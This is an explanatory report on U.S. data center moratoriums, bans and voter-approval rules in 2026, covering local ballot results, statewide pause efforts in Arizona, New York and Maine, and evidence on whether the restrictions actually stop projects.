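As a moratorium nears its end, officials can let it lapse, extend it, adopt permanent rules or ban data centers. Extension has been the most common outcome so far. Of the 101 restrictions in Miklian's data that were no longer in their original form, 46 had been extended. That share may change, because most of the restrictions date from 2026 and many hadn't yet reached their first deadline.

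### Lapse and extension

If officials do nothing before a moratorium expires, the old rules return and a developer can apply under them the next day. Charlotte's 150-day moratorium was due to end on November 5, 2026, but the council voted on October 26 to extend it until no later than October 18, 2027.

Charlotte's published timeline shows how early a city with a short moratorium must decide whether to extend it. The city set aside the first 75 days for study and the last 75 for proposing and adopting rules. Staff briefed the council on an extension on September 14, only three weeks into the second half. The extension took six weeks to adopt because the council voted to schedule a hearing, held it and then voted again.

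By then Charlotte had its impact report, a task force with seven planned meetings, and feedback from six public sessions. That record should help the city show that it took the reasonable steps North Carolina requires before an extension. Another extension would be harder to defend, because the city has now listed the remaining work and given itself 347 more days to do it.

### From a pause to a ban

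Groton, Connecticut, followed its moratorium with a ban that covers fewer data centers. According to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, the one-year moratorium applied to data centers larger than 5,000 square feet, while the ban applies only to those larger than 12,500. Atlanta's ban applies only in the Beltline Overlay District.

Woodford County, Kentucky, passed a permanent ban on data center construction in September 2026, along with restrictions on landfills and large battery storage. The vote was unanimous, and the county was the first in Kentucky to adopt such a ban, according to Urbano (2026) in *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local regulations.

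A ban ends the cycle of studies and extensions and lets developers know not to spend money on a site. Its main legal weakness is that some states don't let a local government exclude a lawful business entirely. Pennsylvania courts presume that such zoning is invalid. Michigan law forbids it where there is a demonstrated need for that land use in the area, unless the community has no suitable location. In those states, a county may be safer allowing data centers in one industrial district under strict conditions.

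How long a ban lasts also depends on who adopted it. A later county government can normally repeal an ordinance like Woodford's, but only voters can repeal the ban that Monterey Park, California, adopted by ballot measure in June. Governing reports that the measure faced no formal opposition campaign. The developer, HMC StratCap, had withdrawn its project in March and said it would stay out of the ballot campaign. After the vote, the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the result "sends a signal that the area is closed for business".

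In Bulloch County, Georgia, a proposed ban failed on September 1, 2026. The county's zoning and any moratorium in force still apply, so the ban's failure doesn't approve any project. The town board in Massena, New York, rejected a temporary pause, which allowed a 400 MW data center to move forward, according to Urbano.

### The tools of permanent rules

Permanent rules that stop short of a ban usually combine several requirements. Many replace by-right approval with a special permit, also called a conditional use permit. North Little Rock, Arkansas, now allows "data center campuses" only in its I-3 industrial zones and requires a conditional use permit and proof that the project won't strain local electric and water utilities. The planning commission in Prince William County, Virginia, recommended in September that the county end by-right data center development.

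A special permit gives neighbors a hearing and lets officials set conditions for a particular site. But in many states, a board deciding on a permit has to act somewhat like a court, approving any project that meets the written standards and refusing one only on evidence. Whether a standard like North Little Rock's can block a project therefore depends on how it defines strain. If the electric company testifies that it can serve the project, the council may have little basis for refusing the permit.

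Setbacks are easy to write and check, but they can effectively ban data centers on small sites. Suppose a county requires 750 feet between a data center and every property line. A square 100-acre site measures about 2,087 feet on each side, so the builder could use only a 587-foot square, or about 8 acres (8 percent of the site). A square 1,000-acre site would keep about 597 usable acres, or 60 percent. This difference could push developers toward the huge campuses that residents often like least. Requiring the setback only from homes would avoid some of this effect.

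Noise limits address the nuisance directly and let the developer decide how to meet them, but they fail when no one enforces them. Inspectors need a calibrated meter and have to be willing to use it at night, and a fine of $500 a day adds up to only $182,500 a year, which a large data center could treat as a routine expense. A county has more leverage before the building opens, when it can require an independent noise test as a condition of the occupancy permit.

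Water and power disclosures let officials compare a data center's demand with what the utilities can supply. Texas' water survey shows how a disclosure rule fails when companies face little penalty for ignoring it. A local government can avoid that problem by treating an application as incomplete until it includes the highest daily water demand, the maximum electrical load and the cooling method. The government also has to be free to publish this information. Eugene, Oregon, has banned city employees from signing nondisclosure agreements for data centers, Urbano reports.

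In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises things that zoning can't easily require, such as job training or money for a park. The agreement can fail if the developer sells the campus and the contract doesn't bind the buyer, or if residents have no right to enforce it. The Supreme Court requires that what officials demand in exchange for a permit be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), it held that fees set by legislation aren't exempt from that test.

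A decommissioning bond pays to remove buildings and equipment if the owner abandons them. A bank or insurer guarantees the money, which protects taxpayers even if the company goes bankrupt. The usual mistake is to set the amount once instead of updating it with periodic new estimates. If removal would cost $10 million today and the cost rises 3 percent a year, it will reach about $18 million in 20 years, and the original bond will cover little more than half.

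In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires hyperscale developers to give the community financial guarantees, but only if they want certain tax incentives.

Small towns may struggle to write all this themselves. The North Dakota League of Cities offers a model data center ordinance as a starting point, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

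### Grove City's voter-approval rule

Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, adopted a different kind of permanent rule on November 3. Issue 28 gives the final decision on large projects to voters. As Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, explains, it requires a public vote on any development that would use more than one of these amounts:

- 50 acres of land
- 20 MW of electricity
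- 500,000 gallons of water a day

It also sets enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community.

A data center would normally reach the electricity limit well before the water limit. A 50 MW site that removes all its heat by evaporation withdraws about 620,000 gallons a day, so a 20 MW site would withdraw about 248,000. A site would need roughly 40 MW to reach 500,000 gallons. The water limit will matter mostly for other businesses, such as bottling plants.

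A developer could build 19 MW on 49 acres without a vote and then propose another 19 MW next door. To prevent this, the city would have to count phases and neighboring projects together, as Savannah's draft moratorium does. The acreage limit also isn't restricted to data centers, so a 60-acre business park that nobody opposes might have to wait for an election.

The rule's legal strength probably depends on what approval a project needs. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld another Ohio city's requirement that voters approve land-use changes. But Ohio's Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters can't hold referendums on administrative decisions, such as approval of a site plan. Grove City's rule would therefore be easier to defend if a data center needed a rezoning than if the land were already zoned for it. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the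 ballot this year* (2026) describes similar doubts from a judge elsewhere, who let a referendum proceed but warned that its result could be invalidated.

Janesville, Wisconsin, instead requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a single site, a former General Motors property. Viridian Partners has proposed an 800 MW, 11-building campus there at an estimated cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia, an online election reference.

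### Counting the votes of November 3

Grove City and Janesville were among dozens of places that voted on data centers in the November midterms. Miklian counted 42 questions in 39 jurisdictions across eight states and found that voters decided all of them against data centers. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 measures in 10 states. Bonatesta, writing for Ballotpedia, also counted 41 and reported that the industry's side won one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

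Sorting the questions by type shows that Miklian's and Bonatesta's counts are very close:

| Type of question | Bonatesta | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restrictions that passed | 25 | 26 |
| Binding permissions or project arrangements that failed | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory questions supporting restrictions, which passed | 2 | 3 |
| Advisory questions supporting data centers, which failed | 7 | 7 |
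| Harwood's review rule, which failed | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

Miklian included only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's measure covered large industrial projects in general, and leaving it out removes North Dakota, reducing the count from ten states to nine. The ninth may be Wisconsin, since Janesville's measure sets a cost limit for any development on the site.

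The polling firm Redbud Consulting made a third count and found 45 measures, according to Rogelberg (2026), *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Maine probably explains why this is four more than Bonatesta's 41, since Bonatesta lists four measures there but at least eight Maine towns voted. Maine's results are easy to miss because the state doesn't report local questions (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), so each town's count has to come from the town itself.

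Ohio had 21 of Bonatesta's 41 measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans. Bonatesta counts only three full bans in Ohio, probably because Ballotpedia classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. Four of Ohio's measures were rezonings that Wilmington voters rejected.

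### Maine's eight towns

North Berwick adopted a permanent ban with 78 percent of the vote, and seven other Maine towns adopted 180-day bans, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026) reports that the vote in Wiscasset was 1,363 to 712, or 66 percent in favor.

North Berwick deliberately skipped a moratorium. Its officials said a ban sent straight to the November ballot could take effect sooner than a pause, according to *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium* (Oss, 2026). The other towns mainly wanted time. The Maine Monitor's *Here are the Maine towns weighing data center bans* reports that at least 21 Maine municipalities had already acted, and that most of the pauses could last until spring, when the state might take up the issue again. A 180-day pause starting on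 election day would end on May 2, 2027. Towns still waiting for the state then could renew their pauses, but Maine law would require them to show progress on their own rules.

### What the lopsided results prove

The restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote on Miklian's 42 ballot questions, with a median of 77.2 percent. These results are much better evidence of local opinion than a crowded hearing, because every registered voter in the town could vote in a regular election, and they show that opposition in these places extends well beyond a few vocal residents.

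Voters in both Republican and Democratic areas backed restrictions. Miklian matched 38 of the jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent took the restrictive side. In Granville, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent did.

The votes are weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because the places that held them weren't a random sample. The 39 jurisdictions are about one in a thousand of the country's counties, municipalities and townships. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Getting an initiative on the ballot takes signatures, so opponents in those places were already organized. In Ohio they also had help from Conserve Ohio,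 a campaign against data centers that worked with leaders in many communities on ballot language, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). A town where most people welcomed a data center would have had little reason to hold a vote. Selection can't fully explain the Ohio results, though, because 71 percent of residents in a statewide October poll favored a temporary ban.

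Campaigning may also affect the results. Harwood's measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. Voters rejected it 325 to 105, or 76 percent against, almost exactly the margin by which restrictions typically won elsewhere. The mayor opposed it, and the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, a resident who campaigned for the measure, told Minot Daily News that the ballot summary had also been rewritten to make the measure sound more burdensome.

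But the measure on Harwood's ballot wouldn't have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Mayor Blake Hankey said it could have affected other businesses and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size". People who disliked the data center could have voted no for that reason, so the result is poor evidence that Harwood wants more data centers.

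Some towns also risked little by voting for a restriction. Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, considered a six-month ban although a data center was unlikely to be built there, according to *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026). Voters in such a town aren't turning down a particular developer's jobs or tax payments. The votes in Wilmington and Janesville are better evidence of how residents weigh a real offer, because each concerned specific land. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to hold two more such votes in December, on bonds for two data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on a ban.

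## Asking the state for a pause: Arizona, New York and Maine

Many of the Maine towns that paused data centers in 2026 did so to give the state time to act. A statewide pause covers every county, but it requires a law or a governor's order. New York's governor ordered one in July, Maine's governor vetoed a bill for one in April, and Arizona's attorney general has promised to help draft another.

### Kris Mayes' call

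On August 31, 2026, Kris Mayes, Arizona's Democratic attorney general, urged the legislature and Governor Katie Hobbs to halt data center approvals until the state had a plan for the industry's growth. In her office's *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, she mainly cited energy bills and water. Arizona Public Service and Tucson Electric Power had asked for double-digit rate increases, partly to pay for equipment to serve data centers. The federal government had also just cut Arizona's Colorado River supply by almost 30 percent.

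Mayes cited a 2025 estimate that data centers' water demand around Phoenix could rise by more than 450 percent if developers built every planned project. That is an upper limit, since developers cancel many projects, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much water the data centers would use. Air cooling would save water but release more heat outdoors. Mayes also cited an Arizona State University study that found data centers can warm the air nearby by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit.

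The river cut is a good reason to plan before adding large water users, though a pause wouldn't restore the lost water. A pause on all data centers would stop even those that use almost no water for cooling. Limiting the pause to data centers that use evaporative cooling would fit the water argument better, but it would do nothing about electric bills.

### What an attorney general can do

Mayes had to ask for a law because her office can't impose a pause. It enforces existing laws, including those on air quality, the environment and nuisances. In January, it reached an $11 million settlement with Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox (De Leon, 2026, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*). The money pays to replace neighbors' dry wells, and the dairy agreed to stop irrigating 2,000 acres over 12 years.

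Mayes has also challenged an agreement that lets Tucson Electric Power and the developer Beale set electricity rates between themselves. The Arizona Corporation Commission, an elected board that regulates utilities, had approved the agreement. The Attorney General's Office argues that the state constitution gives the commission alone the power to set rates. Cases like these can't stop approvals across the state, though they can change what one company does.

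Arizona law lets local governments adopt moratoriums on development only in limited circumstances, as State Senator Lauren Kuby (2026) noted in a complaint about a zoning change in Chino Valley.

### Hobbs' refusal and the industry's reply

Hobbs, also a Democrat, rejected the idea on September 3. "I don't think a statewide moratorium is the answer," she said, according to *Gov. Hobbs won’t pause Arizona data center development* (2026). She argued that data centers make sense in some places and are an important part of the state's high-tech economy, as long as they pay for themselves and don't raise other customers' bills. In December 2025, she had told reporters that the property tax revenue was "really helpful to some cities that are growing", ABC15 reported.

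Hobbs' approach depended on rules that Arizona didn't yet have. Earlier in the year, she had proposed a fee on data centers' water use, but it failed in budget negotiations with the Republican legislature. Her opponent in the November election, Andy Biggs, didn't support a pause either. His running mate, Sine Kerr, said the decision should stay with local communities, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build* (2026).

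The Arizona Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business group, responded to Mayes by challenging supporters of a moratorium to give up the everyday technology that data centers make possible (*Arizona Chamber introduces 'Arizona Offline Pledge' amid calls for data center moratorium*, 2026). The pledge doesn't rebut the case for a moratorium, because a pause on new data centers would leave the existing ones running. Courtney Coolidge, the chamber's executive vice president, made a better argument when she told Arizona Capitol Times that everyone wants the benefits of the digital economy and that those benefits require infrastructure. If demand keeps growing, new data centers will have to be built somewhere, though not necessarily in a desert.

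### The rush to beat the tax-break halt

Arizona had already paused new tax exemptions for data centers. Since 2013, it had exempted data center equipment from sales taxes for up to 10 years on new sites and 20 years on redeveloped ones. Hobbs voted for the exemption as a state senator, but in 2026 she asked legislators to repeal it. In June, they instead agreed to stop granting new exemptions for three years from July 1. Hobbs said this would save $57 million, according to *Katie Hobbs* (Iversen, 2026). The halt makes new data centers more expensive but doesn't stop developers from building them.

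KJZZ (2026) reported that the state received 113 applications for the tax break in the two weeks before the deadline, almost as many as in the previous 13 years. The agency that runs the program said most came from facilities that were already approved or expanding. Mayes later said the agency had approved 107 applications before the halt began, but KJZZ still described those from the final two weeks as undecided on July 14. If legislators announced a construction pause months in advance, they could set off a similar rush with much larger consequences.

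### The Ahwatukee town hall

When Mayes made her call, Menlo Digital was already building a data center campus in the Ahwatukee area of Phoenix. The campus will have five buildings and 257 MW of power, according to ABC15. Craig Evans, who lives a few hundred feet away, chairs a neighborhood group that has asked the city about noise, light, pollution and heat.

Mayes held a town hall about the project on October 14, and dozens of people came. Her office had announced it for Ahwatukee, but *'A very serious health concern'* (Beck, 2026) places it in Mesa. The following month, an attorney for the group filed an $11 million notice of claim against Phoenix, according to *Neighborhood group prepares to sue City of Phoenix over data center* (Schoenheider, 2026). Arizona law requires such a notice before anyone sues a city for money.

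A halt on approvals would do little for Evans and his neighbors, because the campus is already under construction. Mayes' August release also called for a pause on construction, but stopping a half-built project would invite a vested-rights claim. Arizona also has an unusually strong property law, Proposition 207, which voters passed in 2006. It generally entitles owners to compensation when a new land-use law reduces the value of their property. Laws that protect public health and safety are exempt, so the state would want any moratorium bill to include detailed findings about harms to health and safety.

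### Colossus 3 in Cochise County

The largest dispute is in Cochise County, in the state's southeast corner. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion AI data center near Willcox, according to *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026). Elon Musk has named it Colossus 3. A SpaceX subsidiary applied for a county permit on October 30. On November 19, Mayes asked the county's planning commission to wait until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews. If the commission went ahead anyway, she wanted the permit to take effect only after every other approval was in place.

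The three county supervisors voted unanimously on December 1 to send Mayes a reply. They wrote that her request deserved "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" who lived outside the county, according to *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (De Leon, 2026). They argued that state law gives land-use decisions to counties and that the county permit would be "the beginning, not the end, of the process". They also asked whether she wanted the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first.

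The supervisors are right that the county decides first, and Mayes told residents so two days later. It is less clear whether the expert studies should come before the vote. Commissioners can't use studies that come after they vote, but finishing every study first would mean spending heavily on a site the county might reject. Mayes' second request was a reasonable compromise, because the commission could have voted on schedule without letting the permit take effect early.

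County staff recommended approving SpaceX's data center with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). Under the conditions, SpaceX couldn't drill new wells in the Willcox groundwater basin to serve the data center or use groundwater for cooling. It would build in four stages, and no stage could connect to the grid until two local electric cooperatives confirmed they had enough electricity for it.

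Mayes had complained that SpaceX's promises weren't binding. "You better get it in writing," she said. The staff conditions would put the main limits on water and power in writing, but they leave who pays for roads and emergency services to a separate contract. SpaceX and the supervisors would have to agree on that contract before the first building permit, and the planning commission doesn't vote on it.

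SpaceX told De Leon that the site would have no gas turbines or power plant, only backup generators. It also said that its sealed cooling system would be filled once, with 3 million to 6 million gallons of water. A 50 MW data center that removed all its heat by evaporation could use that much in one to two weeks. If the company keeps its promise, groundwater is a weaker reason to oppose Colossus 3 than its electricity demand.

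Staff wrote that dust and noise couldn't be "fully mitigated" at a project of this size. They counted more than 1,000 public comments and called them "overwhelmingly opposed". The letters against the project fill 2,672 pages, compared with 216 for the letters in favor.

According to the supervisors' letter, the developer expects to employ up to 5,500 people during construction and roughly 1,000 permanently. That is 20 permanent jobs per billion dollars invested, about three times the rate Stream Data Centers projects in Genesee County, New York. Officials could ask SpaceX to put the number in the contract.

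The planning commission was due to vote on December 9, 2026. Opponents could appeal its decision to the Board of Supervisors, whose three members rebuked Mayes. Without an appeal, the decision is final.

A statewide pause could apply to Colossus 3 even if the county approved it. Frank Antenori, who chairs the board, said the project would still need state permits for highway access, air quality, hazardous materials and water, then building permits. He expected this to take months. Legislators could write a pause that covers those permits, or one that exempts any project a county has approved.

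### After the November election

According to *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027* (Boan, 2026), Democrats won full control of Arizona's government on November 3 for the first time in 60 years, and Mayes won reelection. On December 3, at a town hall near the Colossus 3 site, Mayes promised her office would help draft a moratorium bill for the session starting in January. More than 40 people spoke, most of them against the project.

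Hobbs may still be an obstacle. Boan reports that her spokesman joined Mayes in saying the legislature would take up a moratorium. But his quoted remarks are about making the tax-break halt permanent and protecting water and electric bills, not pausing construction. Mayes said only that she hoped the governor would sign. The incoming Senate president, Priya Sundareshan, said a moratorium "may well be one way to go". In *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, Priest (2026) expected the issue to cause friction within the party.

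John Kavanagh, who will lead the Senate's Republicans, told Boan that the effort would probably make no difference because more than 100 data centers were already in the pipeline. Mayes' office counts more than 180 that are running, under construction or planned. Kavanagh could be largely right if the bill exempts data centers already planned, but without that exemption the state would face the legal claims that make half-built projects hard to stop.

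The start date matters almost as much. Arizona laws normally take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, unless two-thirds of each chamber passes them as emergency measures. If legislators adjourned on June 30, 2027, an ordinary law would take effect around the end of September, almost ten months after Mayes promised the bill, leaving developers plenty of time to apply. A cutoff date before the law takes effect, like the one Baltimore County used, would reduce the incentive to rush in applications but give developers another reason to sue.

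### New York's executive order

New York avoided that delay when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. The order blocks new data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid. Izaguirre (2026) reported that it was the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers.

In February, two Democratic legislators had proposed a pause of at least three years. In June, the legislature passed the bill that would give large data centers their own electricity rates. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) describes Hochul as using executive authority while she continues to negotiate over broader legislation, and suggests that other governors could copy this approach.

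A governor can issue an order without a legislative vote, so it is faster than a law, but it can do less. Hochul's order works through permits that state agencies already issue. She can tell those agencies to hold applications and study the effects, but she can't use the order to create a tax or change a town's zoning. She or a later governor can also withdraw it. If the new rules aren't ready by July 14, 2027, she will have to decide whether to extend the pause or let it end, as towns do when their moratoriums are about to expire.

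### Maine's veto and South Carolina's resolution

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium three months before Hochul signed her order. The bill, L.D. 307, would have blocked data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April. She wrote that a pause was appropriate in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay, which had strong local support.

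Jay is an example of the problem Hobbs had described in Arizona. A statewide pause would override a town that wants a data center, perhaps because it has lost its main employer and has an empty industrial site to fill. An exemption for Jay would have saved the bill, but other towns with empty mills could then have asked for one too, and each exemption would have weakened the pause. Legislators could instead set a general test for exemptions, such as a vote of local residents and proof that the grid has spare capacity.

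In South Carolina, Republicans, including U.S. Representative Nancy Mace, were among those calling for a freeze on data centers. The resolution for a statewide pause, H. 5286, went to a state House committee, but the legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to file a new resolution in 2027.

| State | Route | Whose approval it needs | Terms | Status in early December 2026 |
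|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Bill that Mayes will help draft | Legislature and governor | Not yet public | Expected in the January session |
| New York | Executive order | Governor | 50 MW or more, up to one year | In force |
| Maine | L.D. 307 | Legislature and governor | 20 MW or more, until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| South Carolina | H. 5286 | Legislature and governor | Statewide pause | Session over |

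### What a state can reach, and what it risks

A state can prevent a developer from getting around one local government by going to another. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of Project Blue, the data center in Mayes' dispute over electricity rates, but the developer continued with the project on land outside the city. A statewide pause would have applied both inside and outside the city.

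States also control most of the prices and permits that towns don't, so they can combine a pause with new electricity rates, limits on groundwater pumping or tighter air permits. In Arizona, a moratorium law alone wouldn't change rates, because the Corporation Commission sets them for investor-owned utilities, and Salt River Project, a large public utility in the Phoenix area, sets its own. Two Democrats, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, won seats on the commission in November after promising strict rules for data centers without endorsing a pause. Republicans will still hold three of the five seats.

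A statewide pause also carries larger risks than a county one. When a county pauses, its residents may lose a project's tax payments and construction work, perhaps to a neighboring county, but a statewide pause may send projects to another state. If the new site is on the same regional grid, customers in the state that paused could still pay higher capacity prices and get none of the revenue.

Towns that support a statewide pause also have reason to check which projects the bill covers. New York's 50 MW threshold leaves smaller projects to local governments, so a town worried about a 40 MW data center still needs its own rules. A legislature that takes up data centers may also override local rules, as West Virginia's did in 2025.

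### The federal proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. Their bill would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. A national pause would prevent projects from moving between states, but it would also cover places with spare power and residents who want the work. The bill sets no fixed end date, so the pause could last for years if Congress failed to agree on the safeguards.

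President Donald Trump wants more data centers. On the day Mayes made her call, he wrote that communities should reject them only if they want to be "backwards and poor", Arizona Capitol Times reported. In July 2025, he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them.

Former Arizona senator Kyrsten Sinema, who leads an industry coalition that includes Google, Microsoft and Meta, told Chandler officials that federal intervention would eventually bypass local zoning, according to Deseret News (2026). The council rejected the project she was promoting. Her warning went further than the order Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed officials to draft a law that would override many state rules on AI but not state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms.

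Congress could still limit local pauses without abolishing local zoning. In 1996, it let local governments decide where cell towers go but barred them from effectively prohibiting wireless service. A similar law for data centers would make bans and repeatedly extended moratoriums much harder to defend, but would probably leave setbacks and noise limits in place.

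## Whether moratoriums stop projects

Far fewer data centers have broken ground in counties that adopted a restriction soon after the developer announced the project. Most of those projects are also very new, which would explain much of the difference even if the restrictions had no effect. Miklian tried to separate the effect of the restrictions from that of project age and found a modest reduction in construction, but could not rule out no effect. Companies that track "blocked" investment report totals that suggest a much larger effect, but those totals include projects that developers later moved, redesigned or got approved.

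### How Miklian matched projects to restrictions

Miklian compiled 2,191 data center projects from federal air-permit and facility records and three other inventories, including one by the research group Epoch AI. He matched the projects by county with the 603 restrictions.

His construction comparison uses the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. He calls a project "exposed" if any government in its county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. Thirty-three counties adopted their first restriction within that six-month window after their first project announcement, and only nine did so in the next six months.

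This is where the 898 projects stood by October 2026:

| Status | Exposed projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
| Canceled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Announced, not started | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |
| Total | 110 | 788 |

### Why the raw gap misleads

The gap in construction starts is 31 percentage points, but developers announced 86 of the 110 exposed projects in 2026. Those projects had at most ten months to get permits, financing and power before Miklian checked on them. Only 15 of the exposed projects had a full year of follow-up, compared with 472 of the other 788.

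Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size in megawatts. The gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the raw figure. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from exposed projects being 16.8 points less likely to start to their being 2.0 points more likely, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect or none. He also tried periods of three, nine and twelve months, and gave projects equal time to start. Exposed projects were less likely to start in each version, but every confidence interval included zero.

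Across 110 projects, a drop of 7.9 percentage points means about nine fewer construction starts, with a range from 18 fewer to two more. Some of those nine projects may only be delayed.

According to the paper's introduction, restrictions are most likely to halt construction if governments adopt them in the first six months. The comparison can't establish this stronger claim because it doesn't test early restrictions against later ones. The 788 other projects include some whose counties acted later and many whose counties never acted.

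### The surprise about opposition

Miklian found that restrictions had a smaller effect where residents had organized before the vote, the opposite of what he expected. In counties with recorded opposition before the first restriction, 17 of 71 exposed projects had started construction, compared with one of 39 in counties without it.

After the same adjustments, projects in counties with recorded opposition were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than the 788 others, while projects in counties without recorded opposition were 20.2 points less likely. The interval for the 18.8-point difference is 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

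One possible reason is that opposition tends to form around projects already well advanced. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight, but it can also exempt the project from a pause on new applications. Birmingham, for example, exempted two projects already in permitting. A council that acts before residents organize may catch a developer earlier, when the developer has spent less on the site and can leave more cheaply.

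Poor records could also produce this result. "No recorded opposition" means only that four databases had no entry for the county before the vote. In a place with little news coverage, researchers could miss both protests and construction, so its projects would look unopposed and unbuilt. If Miklian's sources missed five construction starts among the 39 projects, the true share started would be 15 percent instead of 3 percent. The finding is therefore weak evidence that protest is useless or counterproductive.

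### Restrictions that came too late or didn't apply

Exposed projects were more than twice as likely as others to be canceled, but many of those cancellations came too early for the restriction to have caused them. Of the 24 canceled projects, ten ended before the county's restriction, six ended in the same month and eight ended afterward. Nine of the cancellation dates come from the reports that documented them, so the decisions may have been earlier. Developers may still have left because they expected a restriction, or because of the same opposition that led to it.

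The order of events is even less clear for the 18 exposed projects that started construction. Miklian has a start month for only three of them, and two of those began before the restriction.

Because projects are matched to restrictions by county, a project can also count as exposed to a restriction that doesn't cover it. Of the 175 pairings Miklian found between the 110 projects and local ordinances, 80 involved a city's ordinance, which doesn't bind land outside the city. Independence, Missouri, expressly exempted a project by the AI computing company Nebius, but that project still counts as exposed. Removing it raises the estimated gap to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. If the ordinances missed many of the other projects too, a pause could have a larger effect on the projects it covers than the 7.9-point estimate suggests.

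Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 57.5 percent had no recorded project to stop, and only a third had one by the month they first acted. A pause in a county with no project may keep developers away, but neither Miklian nor the trackers can count projects that nobody proposed.

### Where the $64 billion figure comes from

News reports and legal briefings often say that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion in data centers. The figure comes from *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report by Data Center Watch, which is a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The report covers research from May 2024 through March 2025 and had come out by mid-May 2025, when the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) discussed it.

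Only $18 billion of the total was for blocked projects, where officials had refused permits or the developer had withdrawn because of local opposition. The other $46 billion was for delayed projects, whose developers were still seeking approval. A $3 billion project in Midlothian, Virginia, counted as delayed even though the county had approved it, because it still needed a substation and power lines that opponents could fight.

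Moratoriums stopped none of the six blocked projects. Developers withdrew four. Peculiar, Missouri, blocked another by removing data centers from its zoning code, and a port authority in Oregon canceled the sixth after voters recalled two officials. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power supply, incentives and the market also matter.

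In a 2026 legal alert, McGuireWoods wrote that as of August, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, "blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects". That estimate came from Data Center Watch, which had finished its research before local governments adopted most of those restrictions, so it couldn't have measured their effects.

In the newest tally, Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition from July through September 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their value at $64 billion, coincidentally the same as the earlier figure, and divides them into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals. That breakdown has no category for temporary moratoriums,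 though they may have contributed to some of the withdrawals.

Johnson also gives a total of $271 million for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. This must be a slip for $271 billion, since one quarter alone came to $64 billion.

### Comparing the tallies

Data Center Watch counted 20 projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, according to a January report in Fortune (2026), and 48 in the whole year, according to a May report in Fortune (2026). Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 in the first quarter of 2026. The number fell to 45 in the second quarter of that year, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), although local governments were adopting more moratoriums. The drop is less surprising if many of the new moratoriums were in places without a project.

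The energy news site Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). By October, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which drew on public records and financial information, put the cost of cancellations far above earlier estimates.

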